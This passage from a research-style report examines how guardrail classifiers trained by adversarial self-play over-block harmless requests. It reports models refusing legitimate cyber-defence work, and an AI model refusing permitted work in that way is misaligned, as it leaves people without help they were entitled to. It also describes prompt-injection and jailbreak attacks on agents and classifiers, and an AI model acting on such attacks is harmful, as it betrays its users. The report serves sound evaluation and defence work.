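Without disguised harmless prompts, every disguised prompt in training is harmful, so one would expect the classifier to block innocent role-plays. The result for PIQA is more surprising, because its questions aren't disguised. The test puts each question and its answer options into a single prompt, and the classifier may have treated this unusual format as a disguise, though Qi and colleagues didn't test that.

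Both reduced versions also caught more harmful prompts than the full one. Qi and colleagues think this may only reflect more cautious filtering. A team that tested only on harmful prompts would have preferred a reduced version that blocks two in five everyday questions.

The full version still catches more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, the classifier from which its training started, with an average of 95.0% over nine test collections compared with 84.7%. On types of attack that Qi and colleagues kept out of training, it misses 26%, down from 54% at an early stage.

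The classifier passes nearly 100% of the ordinary harmless prompts in six standard collections. ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard*, the classifier's model card, reports that Qwen3Guard already passed 100.0% on average across eleven similar collections, including school mathematics problems and news articles. These tests can therefore show that training did no damage, but they leave no room for improvement.

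DARWIN also passes more harmless prompts than a rival classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, on both JBB-Benign (80.0% compared with 59.0%) and XSTest (97.6% compared with 94.0%). However, DARWIN's harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection built to test whether models refuse too much, so they probably resemble these two tests more than they resemble what most users send.

Unnatural training examples caused a similar problem in image classifiers years earlier. Standard adversarial training, which adds faint patterns to the training pictures, often makes a classifier worse at recognising ordinary pictures. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene. Standard adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.9% to 81.2%.

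Poursaeed and colleagues then made a different kind of adversarial picture by changing the internal settings of an image generator, so that the result fooled the classifier but still looked like a photograph. A classifier trained on these pictures was 89.5% accurate on unaltered ones, without the usual loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the pictures' realism, since pictures with an added pattern differ systematically from natural ones. They left out any picture that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because further changes could make it unrealistic.

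Using a generator doesn't guarantee realistic examples. Training on pictures from an earlier generator-based method lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three datasets. A classifier trained on the more natural pictures was right 39.4% of the time when attacked with the faint patterns, compared with 56.7% after standard adversarial training.

The same reasoning suggests that harmless training prompts should resemble what people type. DuoGuard's generator is instructed to write ambiguous prompts, whereas most users try to be understood. Rewritten prompts can teach a classifier about difficult cases, but they are a poor substitute for ordinary prompts.

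### Words and phrases shared with attacks

Words like "exploit" and "payload" are more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones, so a classifier can reasonably raise its score when they appear. But some people use these words every day for honest work, and most of the harmless requests blocked as a result are theirs.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the company Scale of 2,390 real requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. Every request came from a defender. The models refused 12.2% of them, or about 290, with no separate classifier involved.

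The refusal rates varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained attack-like words as one that didn't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the paper on which Campbell's post is based, reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That doesn't show that the words caused the refusals. A request to analyse malicious software is likely to contain the word "payload", but it may also ask for knowledge that an attacker could use. Rewording the same requests would separate the effect of the words from the effect of what is being asked.

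Scale's researchers ran a similar test on statements of permission. Many students had written that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. When the researchers removed these statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models had already refused all of these prompts once, so 21.8% is presumably the rate when the researchers reran the originals. If so, many refusals were partly due to chance, and a student who asked again would often have got an answer.

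*Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that models treat users' explanations for their requests as a basic jailbreaking technique. Adversarial training could well produce this reaction. Self-RedTeam's attacker, for example, often added detailed context or a moral justification. A defender trained on these attacks learns that people who explain themselves are more likely to be dangerous, unless the harmless training prompts contain explanations just as often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* doesn't trace the refusals to the models' training, so this cause is a guess.

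The models were somewhat more willing to help when the prompt described damage already under way. But this effect disappeared when the prompt also contained attack-like words or a statement of permission.

Campbell proposes sending permission to the model as a signal from the surrounding system instead of as text in a prompt. This seems right, because anyone can claim in a prompt to be on the defending team. If the operator has checked who holds an account, a classifier could apply a different standard to that account without relying on what the user writes.

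Some classifiers treat disguising a request as unsafe in itself. The instructions for Qwen3Guard, which DARWIN also uses, list "Jailbreak" as an unsafe category, along with violence and self-harm. A harmless question written in the style of a jailbreak could therefore count as unsafe under those instructions, even though DARWIN's training data labels it harmless. Training on such prompts has to overcome that rule as well as what the classifier learned earlier.

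### Rewrites that change meaning but keep their label

Rewriting can turn "How do I pick my neighbour's lock to rob him?" into "How do locks work?" If the new question keeps the old label, the classifier learns to block harmless questions about locks. It can also learn to let harmful requests through if rewriting makes a harmless request harmful and the label stays the same. Changes in meaning that make the original label wrong are called label drift.

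Even a little label drift can do a lot of damage when a system trains mainly on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose an attacker rewrites 1,000 harmful seeds, and 50 of the rewrites have become harmless but are still labeled harmful. The classifier rightly passes those 50 and wrongly passes 5% of the 950 that are still harmful, or about 48. All 98 look like successful attacks, so about half of the apparent mistakes are correct decisions with a wrong label.

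The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If it misses only 1% of the harmful rewrites, it passes about 10 of them along with the same 50 harmless ones. Five-sixths of its apparent mistakes are then harmless rewrites mislabeled as harmful, although the attacker's rewriting is no worse than before.

When Redwood's injury classifier passed paraphrases of snippets that described injuries, only 21% of those paraphrases still described one. If the paraphrases had kept the original snippets' labels, the other 79% would have trained the classifier to reject harmless text. Redwood's human labellers prevented this, but automated self-play produces too many prompts for people to check.

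DARWIN instead filters its rewrites with Gemma, a 31-billion-parameter language model from Google. Gemma compares each rewrite with the original and discards the rewrite if the task has changed, the wording has become vague, or the true label is different. In the example with 98 apparent successes, a filter that removed 45 of the 50 drifted prompts and kept all the others would reduce the share of wrong labels from about half to about 9%. Qi and colleagues don't report how many prompts their filter removes or how many wrong labels it leaves. A team could estimate how many wrong labels are left by having people read a few hundred of the remaining prompts.

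An attacker can also learn to exploit a filter's mistakes. If DuoGuard's rating model mistakes a harmless rewrite for a harmful one, the generator is credited with fooling the classifier when it hasn't, and training leads it to produce more prompts like that one. DARWIN's attacker doesn't learn in this way, but it makes 20 attempts per prompt, so there are many chances for a rewrite to lose its harmful meaning and appear to succeed.

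How a filter handles borderline prompts in the training data also affects over-blocking. DuoGuard keeps prompts with the middle harm rating, 3 out of 5, only if they come from harmful seeds. The classifier therefore sees these prompts only with the label "harmful" and can't learn from them that some are fine. Redwood made a similar choice when it treated "unsure" labels as injuries. A team may want this much caution, but its classifier will likely block more harmless requests.

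To check for drift in the image experiments, Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 altered pictures to three people. The majority's answer matched the intended label for 99.2% of the pictures. The meaning of a prompt is harder to judge than whether a picture shows a bedroom, so text systems probably have more drift.

### Rewards that punish a miss more than a false alarm

Even with perfect labels, the costs that training assigns to errors affect how readily a classifier blocks. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, m the cost of letting a harmful input through, and f the cost of blocking a harmless one. Passing the input has an expected cost of p · m, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · f. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

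p > f / (f + m)

If blocking a harmless input is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the classifier should block inputs that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If allowing a harmful input is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 10%, even though up to nine in ten of the inputs blocked near that threshold will be harmless. This may be sensible for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

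Blocking harmless requests is harder to defend when nobody has chosen to do it. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful requests and gives full reward for refusing them, so false alarms can't occur in training and are never penalized. The formula then gives a threshold of 0, and training can lead to the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, try to prevent this by penalising safe but useless behaviour. Their defender is a language-model agent that uses tools to carry out tasks such as shopping or banking. The attacker writes prompt injections and can revise them after seeing how the agent reacts. At the end, programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. The agent then receives one of three rewards:

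- 1 if it completed the task and the attack failed
- −0.2 if the attack failed but so did the task
- −1 if the attack succeeded, whether or not the agent completed the task

The average reward is then

1.2 × (share of tasks completed safely) − 0.8 × (share of attacks that succeed) − 0.2

The penalty for a failed task makes safe completion count one and a half times as much as preventing an attack. Without the penalty, the two would count equally, with weights of 1 and −1.

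The penalty for stopping has a smaller effect on a single decision. Suppose the agent must either stop or continue, and continuing leads to a successful attack with probability q and to a safely completed task otherwise. Continuing earns 1 − 2q on average and stopping earns −0.2, so the agent should continue as long as q is below 60%. Without the penalty, the limit would be 50%. If completing the task also earned nothing, any risk would be a reason to stop. The reward for completing tasks therefore accounts for most of the agent's tolerance for risk, and the penalty adds to it.

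The agent's training has two main stages. It first trains together with the attacker, and each side also meets earlier versions of the other. A quarter of the tasks at this stage contain no attack. It then learns from 5,760 demonstrations by stronger models, and Zhang and colleagues kept only demonstrations in which the model completed the task safely. In 853 of these, the model never encountered an attack. These are the averages over three evaluation runs:

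| Version of the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| After training with the attacker | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After the demonstrations | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The agent became much safer and lost none of its ability to complete ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't train an agent without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed. An agent trained with the same rewards, but only on fixed attacks, completed 75.6% of ordinary tasks, slightly fewer than before training. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result isn't evidence that the rewards alone are sufficient.

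Training can also make an agent worse for some users without changing its average performance. In a separate evaluation on the standard versions of the same tasks, the agent completed 127 of 157 ordinary tasks both before and after training. But it completed fewer banking tasks (11 of 16, down from 15) and more shopping tasks (12 of 20, up from 7). With so few tasks per area, some of this is chance, but a bank would still want to check how the agent performs on banking tasks before using it.

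For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested several models that other teams had trained for safety. Adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time against one of them, Lifelong Defender, but it completed just 7.6% of ordinary tasks. Attacks rarely succeed against an agent that does almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that these models started from different base models and that their failures may not be refusals, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training made them useless.

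A separate classifier can't complete tasks, but its training could include a similar penalty for each harmless request it blocks. This penalty helps only if the training data include requests like those users send, because it applies only to training examples.

### A training mix far more harmful than real traffic

In the bedtime story example, the classifier gave a score of 90% after training on data that was half harmful. On a real service, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful, so the chance that a request with the same score is harmful would be far below 90%.

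A score combines two things: how common harmful inputs are in general, and how much more typical this particular input is of harmful inputs than of harmless ones. Written as odds, the two multiply:

odds of harm = odds at the base rate × (how often harmful inputs look like this ÷ how often harmless inputs do)

At a training base rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, therefore means that inputs like this are nine times as frequent among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. Moving to a new base rate changes only the first factor. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and the correction is

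log-odds in use = log-odds of the score − log-odds of the training base rate + log-odds of the base rate in use

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For a score of 0.9, a training base rate of 50% and a base rate in use of 0.1%, this gives

2.20 − 0 − 6.91 = −4.71

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. The parent's request has a score of 90%, but more than 99 out of 100 requests like it are harmless. To reach even odds of harm on this service, a request would need a score of 0.999.

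Harmful prompts make up 10% of DARWIN's training data, which is closer to real traffic but still a hundred times their share of this service's requests. For a classifier trained at that base rate, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 7.5% that a request to this service is harmful.

The correction is exact if the scores are accurate on the training data and only the proportions of harmful and harmless inputs change in use. Harmful inputs must still resemble the harmful training inputs, and harmless ones the harmless training inputs. Self-play violates this condition by design, since the attacker looks for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The correction shows how large the effect of the base rate can be, but it can't predict a particular classifier's error rates.

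The effect on users is easier to see in numbers of requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, it blocks 950 and passes 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 9,990 and passes 989,010.

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked requests, or 8.7%, are harmful. The other blocks all affect people who did nothing wrong. With the same classifier and a million requests, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

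| Base rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

A team that tests its classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts sees one false block for every 95 correct ones, as in the first row. Its users' traffic is closer to the last row, where 0.1% of prompts are harmful and there are more than ten false blocks for every correct one. At that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for correct blocks to be at least as common as false ones.

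Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once each day if errors were spread evenly. In practice, errors are likely to fall mainly on certain people. A nurse who asks about overdoses may be blocked every week, even if someone who asks for recipes never is.

Training on the real mix of harmful and harmless requests isn't practical. At a base rate of 0.1%, DARWIN's 10,000 training examples would include only ten harmful ones, far too few to learn from. Teams therefore need to train on data with a larger share of harmful examples than real traffic has, then correct for the difference, for example by giving errors on harmless examples more weight or by resetting the threshold after training.

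The classifier could still be useful even though most of its blocks are wrong. Its 950 correct blocks might prevent serious harm, while most of the 9,990 false ones only waste a few minutes. Whether it is worth using depends on what it blocks and on whether users have another way to get help.

### Evidence from live traffic

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report how their classifiers perform on live traffic. The nearest comparison is with classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic data without self-play. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two generations of the system, each with one classifier for users' messages and another for the chatbot's replies.

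The training data start from a written list of permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's chatbot Claude uses the list to generate many prompts and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then varies these by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. This resembles a single round of self-play with a varied attacker, but the attacker doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes.

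The 183 people who attacked the first version, a prototype, spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a single method that made the protected model answer all ten forbidden questions. But Anthropic found that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical. The attacks hadn't revealed these problems because the participants were all trying to get forbidden answers.

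Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and a random sample of 5,000 conversations from real users. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers, and refusals in the real conversations rose by 0.38%. If that figure is in percentage points, it amounts to 19 more refusals in the sample. The increase wasn't statistically significant, so the sample is compatible with no increase, but also with a somewhat larger one. On a service with a million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more refusals a day.

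The successor shows that a classifier can block most known jailbreaks without refusing much more ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that self-play would achieve the same. Anthropic designed the prototype to block specific scientific knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and few ordinary requests involve these subjects. DuoGuard covers twelve categories of harm, some as broad as hate or privacy, so many more harmless requests could resemble what it blocks.

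To reduce false alarms, Anthropic also trained the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor. Anthropic doesn't report results without these queries, so their contribution is unknown. DuoGuard uses 150,000 prompts from a log of real chats for a similar purpose. Real chats should be closer to ordinary traffic, because paid writers may not think of the odd, misspelled or half-finished things that users send.

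Real chats also include some harmful requests. If a team labelled 150,000 requests from real chats harmless without checking them, and 0.1% were harmful, it would train its classifier to allow 150 harmful requests. Removing every request that an existing classifier flags would catch many of these, but it would also remove the harmless requests it wrongly flags, which are the most important examples for training the new classifier.

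A random sample of chats also includes few from small groups of users. The cyber-defence students' requests would rarely appear, so the classifier could block many of them and still do very well on the sample. A team that wants to serve such users has to collect their requests separately and give them enough weight in training.

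## How the gap is measured

A defender that stops 95% of its attacker's inputs may be strong, or its attacker may be weak. The success rate during training doesn't show which, because both players change from round to round. If attacks succeed 20% of the time in every round, both players may be improving at the same pace, or neither may be improving. The training score also covers only inputs this attacker wrote, labeled by the judge used to train both players. Measuring the gap requires attacks and harmless requests from sources outside the training, and a threshold that stays fixed during the test.

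### Cross-play

Cross-play shows whether the players made progress at all. Engineers save a copy of the attacker and the defender after each round, then test every saved attacker against every saved defender. In this invented example with three rounds, each number is the share of attacks that succeed:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 20% | 15% | 45% |
| Attacker 2 | 40% | 20% | 18% |
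| Attacker 3 | 42% | 41% | 20% |

During training, the team sees only the diagonal, where each defender meets the attacker from its own round, and the diagonal stays at 20%. The first column shows that the attackers improved, since later ones beat Defender 1 twice as often. The first row shows that Defender 3 has lost its resistance to Attacker 1. Defender 2 has the lowest average (25%) and the lowest worst case (41%), so the team should release it instead of the latest version.

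*FORK* includes a test of this kind for a guardrail that protects AI agents. The guardrail is a language model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes and writes a short message with each rejection. Its weights stay fixed, and it learns by revising a written list of skills, such as rejecting an outcome again when the attacker requests it in another form. The attacker keeps its own list of skills and reads every rejection message. Each training task pairs a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same simulated setting, and the attacker gets five attempts.

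After four updates on each side, the team ran all the attackers against all the guardrails on the 65 training pairs. These are the averages over the attackers:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| After the first update | 36.5% | 63.0% |
| After the second update | 32.7% | 64.1% |
| After later updates | 32.7–37.5% | 61.7–64.1% |

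Without a guardrail, about 97% of the attacks succeed. All of the lasting improvement from training came in the first two updates, after which attack success stayed between roughly 33% and 38%. Each new attacker did slightly better than the previous one against the current guardrail, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. One training pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so two of those three gains each amount to a single extra task.

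No attacker was the strongest against every guardrail, which is a reason to keep the old attackers. The team released the guardrail from the second update because it had the lowest average and the lowest worst case, 35.9%.

Attack success rates don't measure over-blocking, so the team also ran the harmless tasks with no attacker present. The agent completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of them, depending on the guardrail, and it completed no fewer with the released version than with no guardrail.

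*FORK* warns that all these results are in-sample. They come from the tasks the players trained on, so they don't estimate performance on new ones. The paper tests that separately on 474 new scenarios, with the same agent and guardrail model but a different language model as the attacker. Attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, about as often as in training. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks with the guardrail than without it, a drop that had not appeared in training. It completed 77.9% with the guardrail and 81.8% without it on the new scenarios, and 76.3% and 85.6% on AgentDojo, a published benchmark.

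The same test included an untrained version of the guardrail that gives the same fixed message whenever it rejects something. Attacks succeeded against it 30.3% of the time, slightly less often than against the trained version, but the agent completed only 70.9% of the harmless tasks. Training mainly made the guardrail interfere less with harmless tasks, an improvement that measuring attacks alone would have missed. Each version comes from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

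### Held-out attacks and who judges them

The attackers in a cross-play table usually start from the same model and the same seeds, so they may share blind spots. Adding attackers from a second training run reduces this problem a little. Human testers, published jailbreak collections and attackers built by another team help more, because they don't depend on the choices that shaped the training.

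A fixed collection of attacks is easy to reuse, but it can make a system look much safer than it is. AgentDojo's attacks, which don't change in response to the defense, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against the two strongest agents in *FORK* when there was no guardrail. The paper's adaptive attacker succeeded 66.3% and 73.9% of the time against the same agents. It also had more attempts and could alter the user's message, so adaptation doesn't account for the whole difference.

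Human testers adapt too, and their success rate depends on how long they keep trying. A better measure is the time or number of attempts they need to get their first success. Redwood Research recorded a similar measure for its injury classifier, the minutes testers took per successful snippet. Such times can be compared only if the testers have similar skills and tools.

The measurement also depends on what counts as a success. In Safety Self-Play, Wang and colleagues use one language model as the judge for both players' rewards. Testing with the same judge would repeat any mistakes that judge made in training. *FORK* avoids this by using a program to check what changed in the simulated environment, so an agent's claim to have sent money counts only if the money moved.

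A different judge can also be wrong. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 answers that HarmBench's automated scoring had marked as harmful, and only 3 met the paper's stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

When a classifier screens prompts, there may be no answer to judge, so evaluators use the label of each test prompt instead. People should check those labels, because a disguise can remove the harm from a request. Testing each request with and without its disguise also helps. If the classifier catches only the plain version, the disguise is the problem. If it misses both, it probably doesn't recognise the subject.

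### Four common test sets

Most guardrail papers measure over-blocking on a few public collections, and none of these is a sample of today's ordinary traffic:

| Test set | Contents | Main difference from ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions, written by hand | Every safe question resembles an unsafe one |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 harmless prompts, about 1,000 of them in a hard subset, plus 600 harmful prompts | A language model wrote the harmless prompts to provoke refusals |
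| ToxicChat | 10,166 messages to a public chatbot demo | About 7% are toxic, and all date from spring 2023 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts with answers, some plain and some disguised | Language models wrote the prompts |

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 safe questions of each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmful meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Another mentions violence in a safe setting such as a video game. The test also includes unsafe questions, made by changing a few words of the safe ones, so a classifier can't do well by blocking or passing everything. Each prompt is a single English sentence.

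*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger because it was produced automatically. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The vote wrongly accepted 16% of harmful prompts, and Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful.

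The hard subset may contain a larger share of wrong labels because it consists of prompts that several leading models refused, and models refuse harmful prompts more readily than harmless ones. If a harmful prompt were ten times as likely as a harmless one to enter the subset, a wrong-label share of 1.8% would become about 15%. A classifier that correctly blocked those mislabeled prompts would look overcautious.

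*ToxicChat* comes closest to ordinary traffic because real users wrote the messages. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept only the first message of each conversation and removed non-English and "noisy" inputs, although ordinary users send plenty of both. To save work, they let an automated filter label 4,668 messages as non-toxic without a human reading them. Jailbreak attempts make up 1.75% of the set.

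The ToxicChat paper measures an early version of the gap, using classifiers trained on fixed data. A classifier trained on six other toxicity datasets combined reached an F1 of 42.7 on ToxicChat and caught 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The same model trained on ToxicChat's training half reached an F1 of 72.1 and caught 83.5% of them.

In WildGuardTest, the test set from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), some prompts are disguised with two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. Three people labelled every prompt. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some labels are debatable, and small differences between the best classifiers may not mean much.

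*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, compares recent classifiers on three of the four sets. The numbers are F1 scores, and WildGuardMix is the collection to which WildGuardTest belongs:

| Classifier | ToxicChat | XSTest | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 63.6 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 71.5 | 92.1 | 87.1 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 65.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 67.7 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
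| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 70.5 | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| PGuard (GRU version), 9B | 74.5 | 88.7 | 85.2 |

All six do worst on ToxicChat, the set that real users wrote. Both sizes of the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also score lowest on ToxicChat out of seven sets, although their scores, 83.5 and 84.5, are much higher. DuoGuard is level with the six, which are far larger, on ToxicChat (70.1) and behind them on XSTest (82.3), though it had trained on other ToxicChat messages.

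F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, so even the best XSTest score could come from 24 false alarms on the safe questions or from 21 misses on the unsafe ones. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their company's guard scores at most one F1 point below the best open guard but raises less than half as many false alarms. The company measured this itself, but guards with such close F1 scores can differ this much in false alarms.

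### Hard and ordinary harmless requests

Hard harmless prompts are useful for finding faults, but the false-positive rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic. The choice of harmless prompts can even change which classifier looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares how often two text classifiers block harmful and harmless prompts. The first blocked harmful prompts 22 percentage points more often than hard harmless ones, and 87 points more often than ordinary harmless ones. For the second, the differences were 71 and 80 points, so it was far better at telling harmful prompts from hard harmless ones but slightly worse when the harmless prompts were ordinary.

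*PGuard* also reports results on everyday prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations, and Alpaca, a collection of instructions written by a language model. Its versions block between 3.7% and 5.1% of these, compared with averages of 6.1% to 15.4% on XSTest and OR-Bench. Even the lowest of these everyday rates would mean 37,000 false blocks per million harmless requests. Both versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more.

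A classifier that rarely blocks one set of harmless prompts may block another set more often. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes that, like Fomin's, read a language model's activations. The probes rarely blocked the harmless prompts in one benchmark but often blocked legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. A service for nurses or security students should therefore also test its classifier on requests from those users.

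### AUROC and the operating point

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the same measure as the AUC in Fomin's experiments. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A classifier that gives every harmful input a score of 0.02 and every harmless one 0.01 has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it blocks nothing.

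A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at any threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. Suppose 5% of harmless requests score higher than every attack, and the other 95% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.95. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, so the classifier catches none of them.

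Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They studied four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares how the prompt's representation moves through the model's layers with known harmless and malicious examples.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, the changes it would cause in the model's weights, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
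- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe scores the model's activations, as in Fomin's experiments.

A fifth detector, included as a baseline, uses only the prompt's perplexity. None of the five was trained by self-play. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all of them with four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks, including 80 prompts collected from real users.

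They set each threshold from a false-positive budget. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of a sample of harmless prompts exceed. They first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless messages from ToxicChat, which stood in for the traffic of a real service:

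| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

All but one of the rates are over budget, and MTK's are 2.3 to 5.4 times too high. Because the threshold was set with only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. A sample of 200 ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a better threshold than 200 Dolly prompts did, so the source of the sample mattered more than its size.

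Setting the thresholds on real users' messages brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's from 95.4% to 70.5%. The original detection rates had depended on blocking far more harmless messages than the budget allowed.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the move from curated to real prompts only at the 5% budget. They also report detection at a stricter budget of 1%, with thresholds set on real users' messages in both cases. The averages for Llama 3 show how little AUROC reveals about this setting:

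| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% budget | Attacks caught, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest AUROC, but at the 1% budget the linear probe catches 41.6% of attacks, more than twice as many as MTK. This is the best result at that budget for any of the four internal detectors on any of the four models.

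The averages also hide large differences between types of attack. At the 5% budget, MTK caught between 72.5% and 96.3% of the jailbreaks collected from real users, depending on the language model. One family of attacks, SAA, adds a string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most SAA prompts had scored just below the threshold used for the 5.4% rate.

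Improving detection of one attack family can reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference examples with ones shaped like SAA prompts. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of SAA.

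MTK's results also vary with the random seed, which determines the reference examples it uses. Among about 50 seeds for each language model, the published seed gave the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. The published runs therefore overstate the method's typical performance, though Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen.

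The attackers in this study didn't adapt to the detectors, so the detection rates are probably optimistic. We don't know how far the numbers apply to classifiers trained by self-play, but any classifier with a threshold can have the same problem. In a scheme like DuoGuard's, the error might go the other way, because the harmless training prompts are harder to classify than ordinary requests. A threshold that blocks 5% of those prompts might block far fewer ordinary requests and let through more harmful requests than necessary.

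### How many harmless requests a test needs

A classifier that makes no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n harmless requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

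XSTest contains 250 safe questions. If a classifier raises no false alarms on them, we can conclude only that its false alarm rate is below about 1.2%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a service needs a rate below 0.1% to keep false blocks from outnumbering correct ones. Showing that a classifier meets this level takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

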